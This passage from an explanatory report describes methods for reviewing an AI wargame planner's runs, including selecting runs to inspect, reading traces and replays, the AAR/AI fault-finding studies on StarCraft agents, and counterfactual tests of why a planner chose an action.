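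One win in one run is very weak evidence. The usual 95% confidence interval for the plan's win rate is 2.5% to 100%, because a plan that wins only 2.5% of the time still has a 2.5% chance of winning its single run. Even this interval is too optimistic if someone selected the run because it won. The 30 plans in the example each have a true win rate of 1%, which is below the interval.

The remedy is to rerun each selected plan with new random seeds. Running each of the 30 plans 20 more times adds 600 runs, a fifth of the original number. If the analyst keeps only plans that win at least three of their 20 new runs, a plan with a true win rate of 1% has about a 0.1% chance of being kept, while a plan with a true win rate of 30% has a 96% chance.

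The original win should not count toward the total, because it is the reason the plan was selected. A plan that wins 12 of 20 new runs has an estimated win rate of 60%, with an interval from about 36% to 81%. If Blue's planners need a more precise estimate, 60 wins in 100 runs would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

If Red's policy makes random choices, a new seed may send the tanks to the front instead of the rear, and the run then tests a different plan. To test a single plan, the analyst should fix Red's choices and vary only the simulator's chance events, letting both vary only when testing the policy. In a simulator such as StarCraft II, where chance plays a small part, 20 seeds may give 20 nearly identical battles. In that case, the analyst should also vary the starting positions and timing slightly.

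Some good plans will be among the losing runs. Suppose that 50 of the 3,000 plans are good and win 40% of the time, while the other 2,950 still win 1%. After one run each, about 20 good plans and 30 bad ones will have won. Inspecting only the wins would miss the other 30 good plans. The best place to find them is among close losses, such as runs in which Red reached the command post with one tank too few. Rerunning the plans behind the 100 closest losses a few times each would identify some of these good plans.

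Close wins are also worth inspecting because they show what nearly stopped Red, and so what Blue could strengthen. The analyst should also pick a few losses at random, since any rule for choosing interesting runs can miss a problem nobody expected. If a simulator fault affects a fifth of the losing runs, a random sample of 14 losses has a 96% chance of including at least one affected run. A quick look at the map replay may be enough for these random losses. For a full reading, an analyst with three confirmed clusters might take a typical win, a close win and a loss from each, for a total of nine runs and about 25 hours of work.

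## Reading one run on the timeline and the map

An analyst who has picked nine runs still has to read them one at a time. A trace is too long to read as text, so software turns it into pictures. Each kind of picture makes some facts easy to find and others easy to miss.

### Three views of the same run

The interface in *AI Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro Symbolic Methods* shows the policy program at the top left and an animated map of the battle at the top right. A timeline below them places each traced routine under the one that called it. Clicking on a routine shows its arguments and return value.

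The policy program shows what Red could have chosen. An officer who has never written code can read a line such as `ACT(["front", "rear", "delay"])` as a list of options and notice that none of them uses the helicopters. The program also shows which rules people wrote. But its text is the same for every run, so the analyst has to look up the network's actual choices on the timeline.

Planning officers will probably find the map the easiest view to use. They can see tanks bunching up at a bridge, or a battalion advancing with no scouts ahead of it, without learning anything about the software. But the map shows only one moment at a time, so they have to compare hour 6 with hour 14 from memory. It also shows where units move but not why. If it displays both sides in full, it includes units that Red didn't know about.

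The timeline connects a movement on the map to the routine that ordered it, and a click then shows the information the routine received. But a routine's width on the timeline has little to do with its importance. On a timeline 1,200 pixels wide that covers 24 hours, a half-hour wait is 25 pixels wide. A function like `choose_axis()`, which takes no simulated time, is a thin line at most, even if its choice decided the battle. Unmarked functions do not appear at all, so if only Red's code is marked, the timeline shows nothing that Blue does.

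### A procedure for one run

An analyst can use the views together in this order:

1. Start from the outcome: who won, at what cost, and which event ended the run.
2. Plot both sides' losses and supplies over time, and look for the turning point.
3. Find the routine that was active at that time, and the routine that called it.
4. Open its arguments to see what information it received.
5. Check what Red could see at that moment, using the stored observations and not the full map.
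6. Follow the consequences forward on the map to the outcome.

Working backward saves a lot of time, because most of a long run has little effect on how it ends. But once the analyst knows that Red won, everything Red did earlier can look like preparation.

A longer version of the invented attack on the command post shows both effects. Red again has ten tanks, but the time limit is now 24 hours. The network also has a fourth option, "probe", in which three tanks fire on the front guard and withdraw. Blue has two tanks at the front and a reserve of six behind the post, covering the farm track. Times count from the start of the run.

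| Time | Red's routines | What happens on the map | Red's latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | `choose_axis()` returns "probe", and `probe()` runs for an hour | Three Red tanks fire on the front guard and withdraw, losing one | Front: 2 tanks. Rear: 6 tanks |
| 07:00 | `hold()` begins, and repeats 26 times | Red waits beside the front road | No change |
| 14:00 | `hold()` | Blue's reserve drives to a village behind the front guard | No change |
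| 19:50 | `hold()` | Fog lifts at the rear | Front: 2 tanks. Rear: none seen |
| 20:00 | `choose_axis()` returns "rear", and `move_and_assault()` runs | Nine Red tanks drive around to the rear and take the post at 20:42 | No change |

Red wins with seven tanks left, and Blue loses three tanks that rush back from the village. The loss curves stay nearly flat until just after hour 20, then climb steeply. `move_and_assault()` is running at that point, following the choice made by the `choose_axis()` call at 20:00. The call's arguments show two tanks at the front and none seen at the rear, so the choice looks sensible.

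That explains the attack but not why the rear was open. It had been open since hour 14, when nobody was shooting and the loss curves were flat. The analyst can find this by comparing the arguments passed to the same routine at two different times. At hour 6, `choose_axis()` received a report of six tanks at the rear, and at hour 20 a report of none. Either the tanks moved in between or the scouts were wrong, and a search of the map between those times shows the reserve leaving.

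A stored estimate of Red's chance of winning might also show the change. An estimate based on the true state should rise at hour 14, while one based on Red's reports can't reflect the empty rear until 19:50.

The fifth step prevents the unfair criticism, based on the full map, that Red wasted six hours beside an undefended rear. The observations show that fog hid the rear from hour 13 until 19:50. Red attacked ten minutes after its scouts could see that the reserve had gone.

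### The story the run seems to tell

By now the analyst probably thinks that Red knew the reserve was at the rear and so made a show of force at the front, waited for the reserve to move, and struck where it had been. Staff colleges teach deceptions like this, and the trace contains every event in this one.

The trace does not show that the probe caused the reserve to move. Blue's plan, which people wrote and the analyst can read, might send the reserve at hour 14 to wherever Blue's reports show the most Red tanks. Blue had reported the three tanks in the probe, but it had also reported nine tanks parked beside the front road for seven hours, so the reserve might have moved the same way even if Red had never fired.

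The trace also does not establish that Red meant the probe to move the reserve. At hour 6, the policy assigned probabilities of 0.38 to probe, 0.36 to delay, 0.20 to front and 0.06 to rear, so with the same reports it would have delayed almost as often as it probed. The network received the report of six tanks at the rear but may not have acted on it. It might have learned to probe because the front guard sometimes runs away, or for no useful reason.

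Red's thirteen-hour wait came from a human-written rule in the policy program, which requires Red to hold after a probe until its scouts' reports change. The network made no choices between 06:00 and 20:00. An analyst who watched only the map would think the network had chosen to wait.

The deception should therefore go into the notes as a hypothesis, to be tested by rerunning the battle without the probe. Whatever the probe was for, Blue's planners can already see a possible weakness in this run. Their plan left the rear empty from hour 14, and a force that came up the farm track took the post in 42 minutes.

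### What people look for in a replay

The best evidence on how people read such runs comes from *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2018), by Penney, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University. They recruited 20 undergraduates, none studying computer science, who had played at least ten hours of StarCraft. The students worked in pairs so that they would think aloud. Each pair studied the same 16-minute replay, which they could pause, rewind and search, and wrote down every event they thought critical to the outcome.

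The researchers told the students that an AI controlled one of the players, but both were human professionals because no AI of the time played well enough for the study. The students generally believed the researchers, and one remarked that the supposed AI "must have been programmed to spam". He attributed a person's habits to a program that didn't exist, which shows how easily a viewer can find a cause that fits the movements on a screen.

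The pairs asked 202 questions aloud:

| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| What is happening, or what happened? | 148 |
| What could happen? | 16 |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 |
| How does the game work? | 9 |
| How good was that action? | 8 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 |

About 73% of the questions were about what was going on, and only 10% were "why" or "why not" questions. Earlier research on other kinds of software had found "why" questions to be among the most common. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, which could have distorted the result, but "what" questions made up the same share of those from the other eight pairs (45 of 62).

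Analysts may need reasons more often than the students asked for them. A StarCraft replay shows actions but not the reasons for them, and the students could question only each other. Penney and colleagues note that people may not ask a question if they don't expect their partner to know the answer. About half of the "why" and "why not" questions came up when something unexpected happened or something expected didn't. A decorated trace can answer some of those questions, so analysts who have one may ask more of them.

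Even simple questions could take many steps to answer. One pair wanted to know whether a player was building anything new. They could have found out from a menu in two clicks, but they checked building after building on the map, which took seven steps. In interviews afterward, the students said that 46% of the moves the researchers asked about were for general monitoring, and another 21% were to update what they already knew. Numbers such as how many tanks are left should stay on the screen, because an analyst who has to keep checking them will have less attention for the planner's decisions.

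The pairs took 34 minutes on average to complete the whole task, about twice the length of the replay, with times ranging from just under 21 minutes to just over 61. At twice the replay length, a 24-hour battle replayed at 60 times real speed would take about 50 minutes to study. At that replay speed, a reserve that needs 20 minutes to drive to the front would make that move on screen in 20 seconds.

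### What they missed

A StarCraft player expands by building a new base, which brings in more resources and leads to a larger army. Eight of the ten pairs listed expansions among the critical decisions. The replay's log shows eight new bases, but only one pair noted them all. Five pairs missed the last one, at 13:45, when there were hundreds of objects and events to follow. Some pairs missed the one at 1:30, when the game had only 13 objects.

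The researchers traced nine of these omissions to something that had drawn the students' attention elsewhere, which in eight cases was a group of units that were fighting or looked as if they might. Similarly, the pairs noted scouting decisions in the first half of the game but almost none after the fighting began, although scouting continued and the students considered it important. Some students may have noticed the later scouting and judged it less critical than the battles, but that explanation is less likely for the missing bases.

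Penney and colleagues interpret this with information foraging theory, which compares a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. Both follow the trail that seems to offer the most for the least effort. A replay has a great many trails that keep changing, though they are short because most answers are a few clicks away. Programmers searching code for a bug instead have a few trails that can be very long. Someone reading a decorated trace may face both problems, because the map has many events at once and the timeline can have many layers of nested routines.

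This is a warning about the second step of the procedure, because loss curves draw an analyst's attention to the fighting, where the students were already looking too much. In the invented attack, the equivalent of missing a base would be missing the reserve's departure at hour 14.

Taking longer may not help. The pair that noted all eight bases took 55 minutes, but two pairs that finished in under 21 minutes noted seven expansion decisions each, and the slowest pair noted six. There were too few pairs to be sure. An easier remedy is to have software mark every movement of a reserve, every change in the scouts' reports and every resupply on the timeline before the analyst starts. Penney and colleagues also suggest a to-do list, borrowed from research on finding errors in spreadsheets. The analyst would note a battle to come back to and carry on with the current question.

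Undergraduates watching a game are a poor substitute for planning officers, who would know from training to watch the reserve. *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), a later article by Penney, Dodge and colleagues, added a study in which experts assessed a real AI, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had beaten one of the world's strongest professional players. The experts were a professional player and shoutcasters, who commentate on matches for a living. Even they had difficulty understanding and judging some of AlphaStar's unconventional behavior.

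When an AI military planner finds new tactics, an officer may be unable to tell from a replay whether an odd move is a blunder or a good idea that no human staff has tried. On the first reading, the officer should record the move without judging it yet.

### Heat maps, path charts and summaries

Other displays leave out the order of events to give a quick overview. The Institute for Systems Engineering Research, part of the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, built several prototypes for a maritime wargame in which a trained agent plays Red. They include heat maps of the agent's paths, charts of its training results, pictures of its network's weights, and graphs of ablation tests, in which developers remove one part of a system and measure what changes. The institute intended the prototypes for mission planners and for people training the agent. The weights are the raw numbers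 inside the network, so they are of little use to a planner.

A heat map colors each part of the map by how much time units spent there or how often they passed through. It can combine a thousand runs in one picture, where a channel that the agent never enters stands out. For a single run, it can be badly misleading. In the invented attack, Blue's six reserve tanks spent 14 hours at the rear, or 84 tank-hours. They then moved near the front and had spent 36 tank-hours there by hour 20. The two guards had spent 40, which brought the total near the front to 76. A heat map of the first 20 hours would therefore show the rear as the most heavily defended part of Blue's position, even though it was empty when Red attacked.

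A path chart draws each unit's route as a line, so it would show the probe, the reserve's drive and the rear attack. But without times beside the lines, a reader couldn't tell whether the reserve left before the attack or in response to it.

The same problem affects claims about an agent's skill. Rinuado, Leonard and Morey (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training*, report that the maritime agents' play showed signs of two principles of war, mass (concentrating strength at the decisive place and time) and economy of force (using as little as possible everywhere else). Two ships that pass through a strait ten hours apart can leave the same color on a heat map as two that pass through together, so evidence of mass has to come from a replay or a chart with times. Even if the replay or chart shows ships gathering, they may do so because each one separately learned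 to take the shortest route. Calling that mass describes the pattern accurately but doesn't explain how the agents came to produce it.

Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a system for explaining teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, combines maps with review tools and decision trees. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. Like the rules Hayes and Shah's system produces, it describes a planner's usual behavior rather than a particular run, but it can help an analyst notice when a run departs from that behavior.

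A summary of many runs can also help readers judge an interpretation of a single run. The software that Sequeira and colleagues used to group StarCraft runs by strategy could show how often a probe comes before a rear attack. Simple counts would help too. If Red probes at hour 6 in 38% of all its runs and in 40% of the runs it wins, the interpretation of the probe as a clever deception looks doubtful.

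## Reviewing decisions in order to find the planner's errors

A planner can reason badly and still win, so an analyst may know exactly what happened in a run and still miss the planner's errors. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts two terms from software engineering. A failure is a visible decision that a knowledgeable person considers inadequate, even if the agent later recovers from it. A fault is the erroneous reasoning behind that decision. For example, if Red drives its tanks into Blue's reserve because it predicted that six Blue tanks would vanish overnight, the move is the failure and the prediction is the fault.

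The students who watched a StarCraft replay without a set procedure overlooked events that they considered important. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) gives the reviewer a fixed series of questions about one decision at a time. Researchers at Oregon State University introduced it in 2020, in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*.

### Seven steps and an inner loop

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief people. A leader collects data during a training exercise, restates its objectives and asks the group what happened, what went wrong and how to improve. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. Soldiers can explain what they were trying to do, but reviewing an AI planner requires a record of its reasoning.

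The table applies the seven steps to the longer version of the invented attack on the command post, in which Red probes the front at hour 6. The answers are invented too.

| Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | The reviewer learns the scenario, Blue's plan and Red's four options |
| 2. Explain the objective | What is the planner trying to achieve? | Red scores only by taking the post within 24 hours |
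| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should the planner do next? | "Delay, because six tanks guard the rear" |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did it do? | "Three tanks fired on the front guard and withdrew, and Red lost one" |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | "To draw the reserve forward" |
| 6. Formalize learning from this decision | Would you let the planner decide this for you? What should change? | "Not yet. It should record how it expects Blue to respond" |
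| 7. Formalize learning overall | What went well, what went badly, and what should change next time? | A summary after several decisions |

A facilitator handles the two opening steps. Steps 3 to 6 form an inner loop, which the reviewer repeats for each decision.

The reviewer says what the planner should do before seeing what it did, which makes it harder to treat every move as sensible in hindsight. In step 5, the reviewer also gives a reason for the move before opening the planner's record. Here the record would show that probing and delaying were almost equally likely, with no prediction about the reserve. The reviewer can then see that the reason "to draw the reserve forward" was their own.

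Reviewers in the early studies also used index cards to note anything good, bad or interesting. The "interesting" category is useful for an odd move that may turn out to be a blunder or a new tactic.

The Army's steps for an after-action review include the opposing commander's intent and the relevant doctrine. AAR/AI has no separate step for either, and reviewers judge by their own standards. A military staff could easily restore both steps. Blue's plan already states Blue's intent, and doctrine would give reviewers a common standard.

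### What the early studies found

The Oregon State group had started with explanations alone. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent choose targets for a tank. Some participants saw a map of the agent's attention, some saw bars showing the rewards it predicted, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both described the agent's workings significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to the next. The researchers later realized that participants had to invent a way of reviewing the agent while trying to understand it.

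They tested AAR/AI on Tug of War, a small game they built in StarCraft II. Two AI players each defend two bases, one at the end of each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 rounds, each player buys buildings that produce troops, which march and fight without further orders. Each of the three troop types beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive, the player with the weakest base loses.

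In the first study, 11 students reviewed one game individually with a researcher. They went through the inner loop at every third round and at the last one, covering eight decisions in about 50 minutes. Many said that the questions kept their thinking organized, although one felt no need for help and some found the questions repetitive. Every student judged at least one decision and justified that judgment.

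Several students were also certain they knew the agent's long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, and its record showed no such plan. An analyst who calls Red's probe a deception could be making the same mistake. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the questions made the students better reviewers.

The second study compared two kinds of record. All 22 students used AAR/AI and watched the same agent make the same decisions. Half saw only the value the agent gave each option, while the other half could also see the future states it had predicted.

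| | Values only | Values and predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Students who drew on the record at least once | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Statements that drew on the record | 20 | 48 |
| Of these, reports of faults or confusion | 4 | 9 |

The reports also differed in content. In all four reports from the values-only group, students disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent its money. Some students who saw predicted futures could identify a particular prediction that had proved wrong. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for useful statistical comparison, but the difference is plausible because nobody can check a prediction that isn't in the record. Reviewers of a military planner that logs only the probability of each option would have much the same problem.

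The way the software first displayed the record also mattered. In screen recordings from 21 of the students, 10 never did more than pan and zoom. Those 10 would have missed any fault that they could see only by expanding part of the diagram.

*Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*, by Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, describes a further study of 17 people, which explored the different ways reviewers look for faults. The researchers had planned to spread a huge printed diagram across a conference table, but the pandemic forced them to work online. They used what they learned to design a larger experiment with a comparison group.

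### Precision and recall

That experiment measured both how many faults people found and how many of their reports were right. Recall is the share of the known faults that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that identify a known fault:

recall = known faults found / known faults present

precision = reports that identify a known fault / all reports

Suppose a planner's record contains five known faults, and two officers review it. No officer reports the same fault twice.

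| Reviewer | Reports | Known faults found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Ames | 4 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Captain Boyd | 20 | 4 | 80% | 20% |

Boyd finds twice as many faults, but the developers also have to check 16 reports that don't lead to a fault. Reporting every entry in the record would give perfect recall but be almost useless. A review method therefore has to improve recall without losing much precision.

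Khanna and colleagues gave reviewers up to two points for each fault, one for marking its location and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Reporting the same fault again earned no more points and lowered precision.

### The controlled comparison

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and no classes in AI. They used a coin flip to assign 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. Everyone watched the same agent play the same game of Tug of War, knew in advance that it would lose, and looked for problems at the same two decisions. Both groups predicted the agent's move before watching it and saw the same diagram of its reasoning.

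The AAR/AI group had to say why the agent acted as it did and what should change. Its members answered similar questions about each problem they found, could label the problem, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The comparison group described what happened and reported problems in any order.

The diagram contained ten known faults. Five were supposed to be wrong predictions of the next state, such as a building producing two powerful troops called immortals in one round when it can make only one. The other five were supposed to be wrong estimates of who would win. The published list appears to swap the type labels on two faults, which would affect the results for each type but not the overall results. All ten faults had arisen naturally during training, but the researchers exaggerated nine because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtle ones.

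| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the evidence is much weaker for precision (p = 0.046) than for recall (p < 0.0001), where it is strongest. Average recall was roughly three times as high in the AAR/AI group as in the comparison group, and for each of the ten faults, more people in the AAR/AI group found it. Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

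This is good evidence that the whole package helped. Such evidence is unusual in this field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) included tests of their methods with people.

It is less clear whether the questions, the labels or the rule about finishing a row made the difference. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, which could explain some of the gain in recall, although people who simply reported more would normally lose precision. Reviewers who used labels about game concepts, counting or the AI's reasoning tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54, but this may be because good reviewers write better labels.

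Even with AAR/AI, the average reviewer missed more than three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had trimmed the diagram to a part that contained all of them. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were probably too short. A single reviewer's failure to find faults is therefore weak evidence that a planner is sound.

Adding reviewers should help find more faults. If each had a 23.3% chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others, five reviewers would find about 73% of the faults. The true figure would probably be lower, since people tend to miss the same difficult faults. The five reviewers would also submit about 66 reports, and more than 50 of those would count against precision. Some of the 50 could still be useful, because even a sensible objection to the agent's strategy counted against precision if it wasn't among the ten known faults.

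### Finding faults in a search tree

The diagram in these studies came from the agent's search. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent works. At each decision, it does the following:

1. It ranks the possible purchases and keeps 20 for itself and 10 for the enemy.
2. It predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations.
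3. It repeats the process from each predicted state with five purchases for itself and three for the enemy, which gives up to 3,000 final states.
4. It estimates its chance of winning from each final state.
5. It works back to the present, assuming that each side picks the purchase that is best for itself.

Neural networks make the rankings, predictions and estimates, so any of them can be wrong. In this invented and much smaller search, one wrong estimate is enough to change Red's decision:

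| Red's option | Red's chance if Blue stays put | Red's chance if Blue counterattacks | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rear | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each option is worth the lower of its two chances, because Blue will choose the reply that hurts Red more. Red therefore attacks from the front. If a faulty network gives 0.60 instead of 0.10, the rear becomes worth 0.60 and Red attacks there. An error that raises the 0.55 to 0.90 would not change Red's choice, because Blue would still counterattack. A reviewer can use the tree to see whether a fault affected this decision.

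Lam and colleagues' interface shows a replay of the game with a timeline of decisions. When the user selects a decision, a graph shows the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 options. The user can then open the tree, which displays each predicted state as a small picture of the board. The tree initially shows only the line of play that the agent rated best, but the user can expand others.

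Five people used it to look for faults: three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent. They worked together for about four hours and chose from 13 games that the agent had lost. Early rounds taught them little because nearly every option had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success just before a sudden drop in that estimate, and at decisions where it varied sharply from one option to another. They found several kinds of fault:

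- A damaged base regained health, which is impossible in the game.
- The enemy had two immortals but no building that could produce them.
- Purchases in the top lane changed the number of troops in the bottom lane, although the lanes are independent.
- The agent predicted that its base would be destroyed, then continued the search and gave itself some chance of winning.
- Two very similar purchases led to nearly identical states, but the agent expected to destroy a different enemy base in each.

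The agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game. The reviewers could still find its faults because checking whether a base has regained health takes much less skill than choosing the best purchase.

The five reviewers worked for four hours, or about 20 person-hours. Thirteen games of up to 40 decisions could have produced 520 trees and more than 1.5 million final states, so the group must have read a tiny fraction of them. Lam and colleagues don't report how many trees the group opened or how many faults it missed, so readers can't calculate its recall. The study also had no comparison group, and the reviewers had built the system they were inspecting.

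Reviewers' strategies for choosing decisions have gaps too. Reviewing only lost games misses faults in games that the agent won despite them. Looking for sudden drops in the agent's estimate misses faults that leave it steady, as when the agent is confidently wrong for ten rounds. The estimate also comes from the same networks that the reviewers are trying to check, so they should review a few random decisions as well.

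The group's most useful idea for a large set of runs was to search automatically for a fault they had already found. After noticing a predicted increase in a base's health, they wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for the same error. The script found it shortly before the loss in four of those games, and some of the predicted gains exceeded 10%.

A military planner that logs its predictions would allow similar checks. A script could look for fuel that increases without a resupply, a destroyed battery that fires, or a battalion that crosses a river where there is no bridge. A person has to notice each type of fault only once, which partly makes up for low recall. Scripts are much less useful for finding poor judgment, such as committing a reserve too early, because those mistakes are harder to define.

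### From the whole run to one prediction

In the controlled comparison, the researchers chose two decisions they knew contained faults. A real reviewer also has to choose which decisions to examine. At the first study's pace of about six minutes per decision, reviewing all 1,000 decisions in a military run would take about 100 hours.

*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) extends AAR/AI to three levels. At the run level, the reviewer looks at charts of the whole game, notes when something interesting happened and chooses decisions to examine. At the decision level, the reviewer predicts the agent's choice, watches the replay and describes what the agent did. At the explanation level, the reviewer follows the agent's predictions through the tree to find out why it made that choice.

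They illustrate this with an invented reviewer, Jane, and faults from their trained agent. The charts show one of the agent's bases losing health rapidly from round 13, and the enemy building up troops in that lane from round 11. Jane looks at round 11 and finds that the enemy bought nine buildings' worth of marines, although the agent had predicted a single immortal. She expects the agent to defend that lane next, but it buys troops for the other lane. The tree for that decision gives most options a 98 to 99% chance of winning, so the agent seems to have underestimated the threat.

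Jane then opens the tree for round 13 and sees two purchases that differ by one marine. The agent gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. She reports this difference and suggests that the network that predicts the next state is too sensitive to marine purchases in this situation.

An unexpected enemy move, like the nine marines, doesn't always mean the agent made an error. The agent assumes that the enemy will make the move that looks worst for the agent, and a real enemy may do something else. If the actual move does less damage than the predicted one, the agent's caution was reasonable. A sound prediction can also be wrong once by chance. A single prediction that breaks the rules of the game is an error, but a reviewer should compare the agent's predictions with what happened in many runs before concluding that it misjudges the enemy.

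For Red's 24-hour run, the run level would include a chart of the location of Blue's reserve, making its departure at hour 14 easy to see. The decision level would cover the calls to `choose_axis()` at hours 6 and 20. At the explanation level, a decorated trace would show the reports and probabilities, but it could show predicted futures only if the planner had produced and saved them.

The three levels are a sensible way to limit reading, but Tabatabai and colleagues present a worked example rather than a user test, so their paper doesn't show how often a reviewer would pick the right decision.

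### What carries over to a military staff

Khanna and colleagues describe their game as a stand-in for dangerous strategic situations such as military operations. The reviewers were game players or AI developers, and none of the studies used military staff. Planning officers know more about the subject and are often familiar with after-action reviews, so they might be better at finding the planner's errors. They might also be more inclined to accept a plan that looks like good doctrine.

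The known faults in the controlled comparison were also clear errors under the rules of a small game. An experienced player can be sure that a base never heals, but an officer often cannot be sure whether a commander should wait another hour. The study gives little evidence about finding faults of that second kind. When a planner does something physically impossible, the officer must also work out whether the planner or the simulator is at fault.

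Tug of War also hides little from its players, who can see all the troops and buildings on both sides but not the enemy's unspent money. The studies therefore hardly test whether a reviewer can tell bad reasoning from bad information, which is essential in a wargame where fog can hide six tanks.

The tree is readable because the agent's search uses quantities that people understand, such as troops, buildings and health. Lam and colleagues warn that some planners search over internal codes with no obvious meaning. Reviewers could still go through such a planner's inner loop, but they couldn't check each predicted state against the rules.

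General searches of the web and of research papers found no replication of the controlled comparison. They did not specifically target military trials, so a staff may have tried AAR/AI without these searches finding it. *How Far Are We?* (2023), a software engineering study, had people record ChatGPT's faults using an adapted version of AAR/AI. This suggests that the steps are adaptable, but the study used them as a standard way to assess ChatGPT and did not test again whether they improve fault-finding.

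*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a related review tool for teams of people and AI agents. The tool plays synchronized videos from both points of view, and a language model answers questions about the agent's behavior using a document that describes how the agent works. A military version could also give the language model the decorated trace, but an analyst would still need to check its answers against the recorded calls.

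A planning officer could report that Red ignored a threat and save the run, leaving the developers to find the faulty prediction. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a similar division of work in medicine. Clinicians would report an AI error, including the output they received and the safe output they expected, and help preserve the evidence. They are not expected to carry out a technical investigation.

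A direct military test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a planner with known faults, give officers the same runs and the same amount of time, and have only half of the officers use AAR/AI. The faults should include poor military judgments as well as impossible predictions, and some of the runs should be wins.

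## Testing why the planner chose an action and why it worked

In the first version of the invented attack, Red's planner chose at 06:10 to attack from the rear, and Red held the command post by 06:52. An analyst will want to know why the planner chose the rear and why the attack succeeded. These questions may have different answers, although the lack of guards at the rear could explain both. The planner may have chosen the rear for some other reason, and the attack succeeded because the rear happened to be unguarded. Or the planner may have chosen the rear because it looked unguarded, but the attack succeeded because of a lucky shot that would also have won the battle from the front.

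An analyst can test why the planner chose to attack the rear by changing the information it was given and checking whether it still makes that choice. This can take seconds. Testing why the attack succeeded means simulating the battle again with a different choice, which can take months of computing.

### Where the trace stops

Most of the decorated trace gives reasons that a person can read. The tanks drove up the farm track because `move_and_assault()` ordered them to, and it did so because `choose_axis()` had returned "rear". The readable reasons stop at ACT, where the network computed the three probabilities in the trace from its learned weights and the numbers that encode the scouts' reports. A developer could log every intermediate number too, but none of them has a name that an officer would recognize.

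The logged probabilities do narrow the question, since 0.46 for the rear against 0.41 for the front means that the random draw played a large part. Logged values and predicted futures would narrow it further. But none of these fields shows what in the reports produced the numbers. At least three accounts fit the same entry:

- The network prefers the rear because the scouts saw nobody there.
- It avoids the front because two tanks guard it, and would go to the rear whoever was waiting.
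- It leans toward the rear whatever the scouts report, because that paid off in training.

An officer would be content with a planner that searches for the unguarded side, but one that ignores reports from the rear will eventually send units into an ambush.

### Changing what the network is told

The analyst can give the network altered reports and read the new probabilities, much as Debrief did with its simulated pilots in 1994. This takes a few calls to the network and no battles. For Red's planner, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

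| Report on the front | Report on the rear | Front | Rear | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tanks | None seen | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 2 tanks | 2 tanks | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| None seen | None seen | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| None seen | 2 tanks | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Adding two tanks at the rear hardly changes the network's choice, but removing the front guard changes it a great deal. So the network was avoiding the front guard, and the analyst who attributed both the choice and the victory to the unguarded rear was wrong about the choice.

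Reading more traces cannot replace this test. In the DeepMind report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) placed two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on. Agent B had trained with every combination of floor and pill position. In mazes like the ones A trained in, the two agents behaved the same way, each turning left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

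The experimenters then moved the pill without changing the floor. With the pill on the left, B still turned left with a probability of 0.996, but A's probability fell to 0.536, little better than chance, because A had been using the floor to decide where to turn. A military planner could similarly learn to choose the rear whenever the front is guarded, without checking that the rear is empty, if the rear happened to be empty in every training scenario with a guarded front.

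The same report describes a similar failure in an agent that appeared to use memory. The agent saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to turn left or right at the far end. It had no internal memory, but it still turned correctly in about 98% of ordinary runs because it walked along the wall on the side it would later need. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall, it turned correctly in 11% of runs for one cue and 0.4% for the other. Red's planner might seem to remember an early scouting report when it is only responding to where its tanks already are.

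The experiments used tiny grid worlds, and the experimenters knew what to look for because they had trained the agents. An analyst has to guess which input matters. Ten reports with three possible values each can be combined in 59,049 ways, and a real observation has far more than ten parts.

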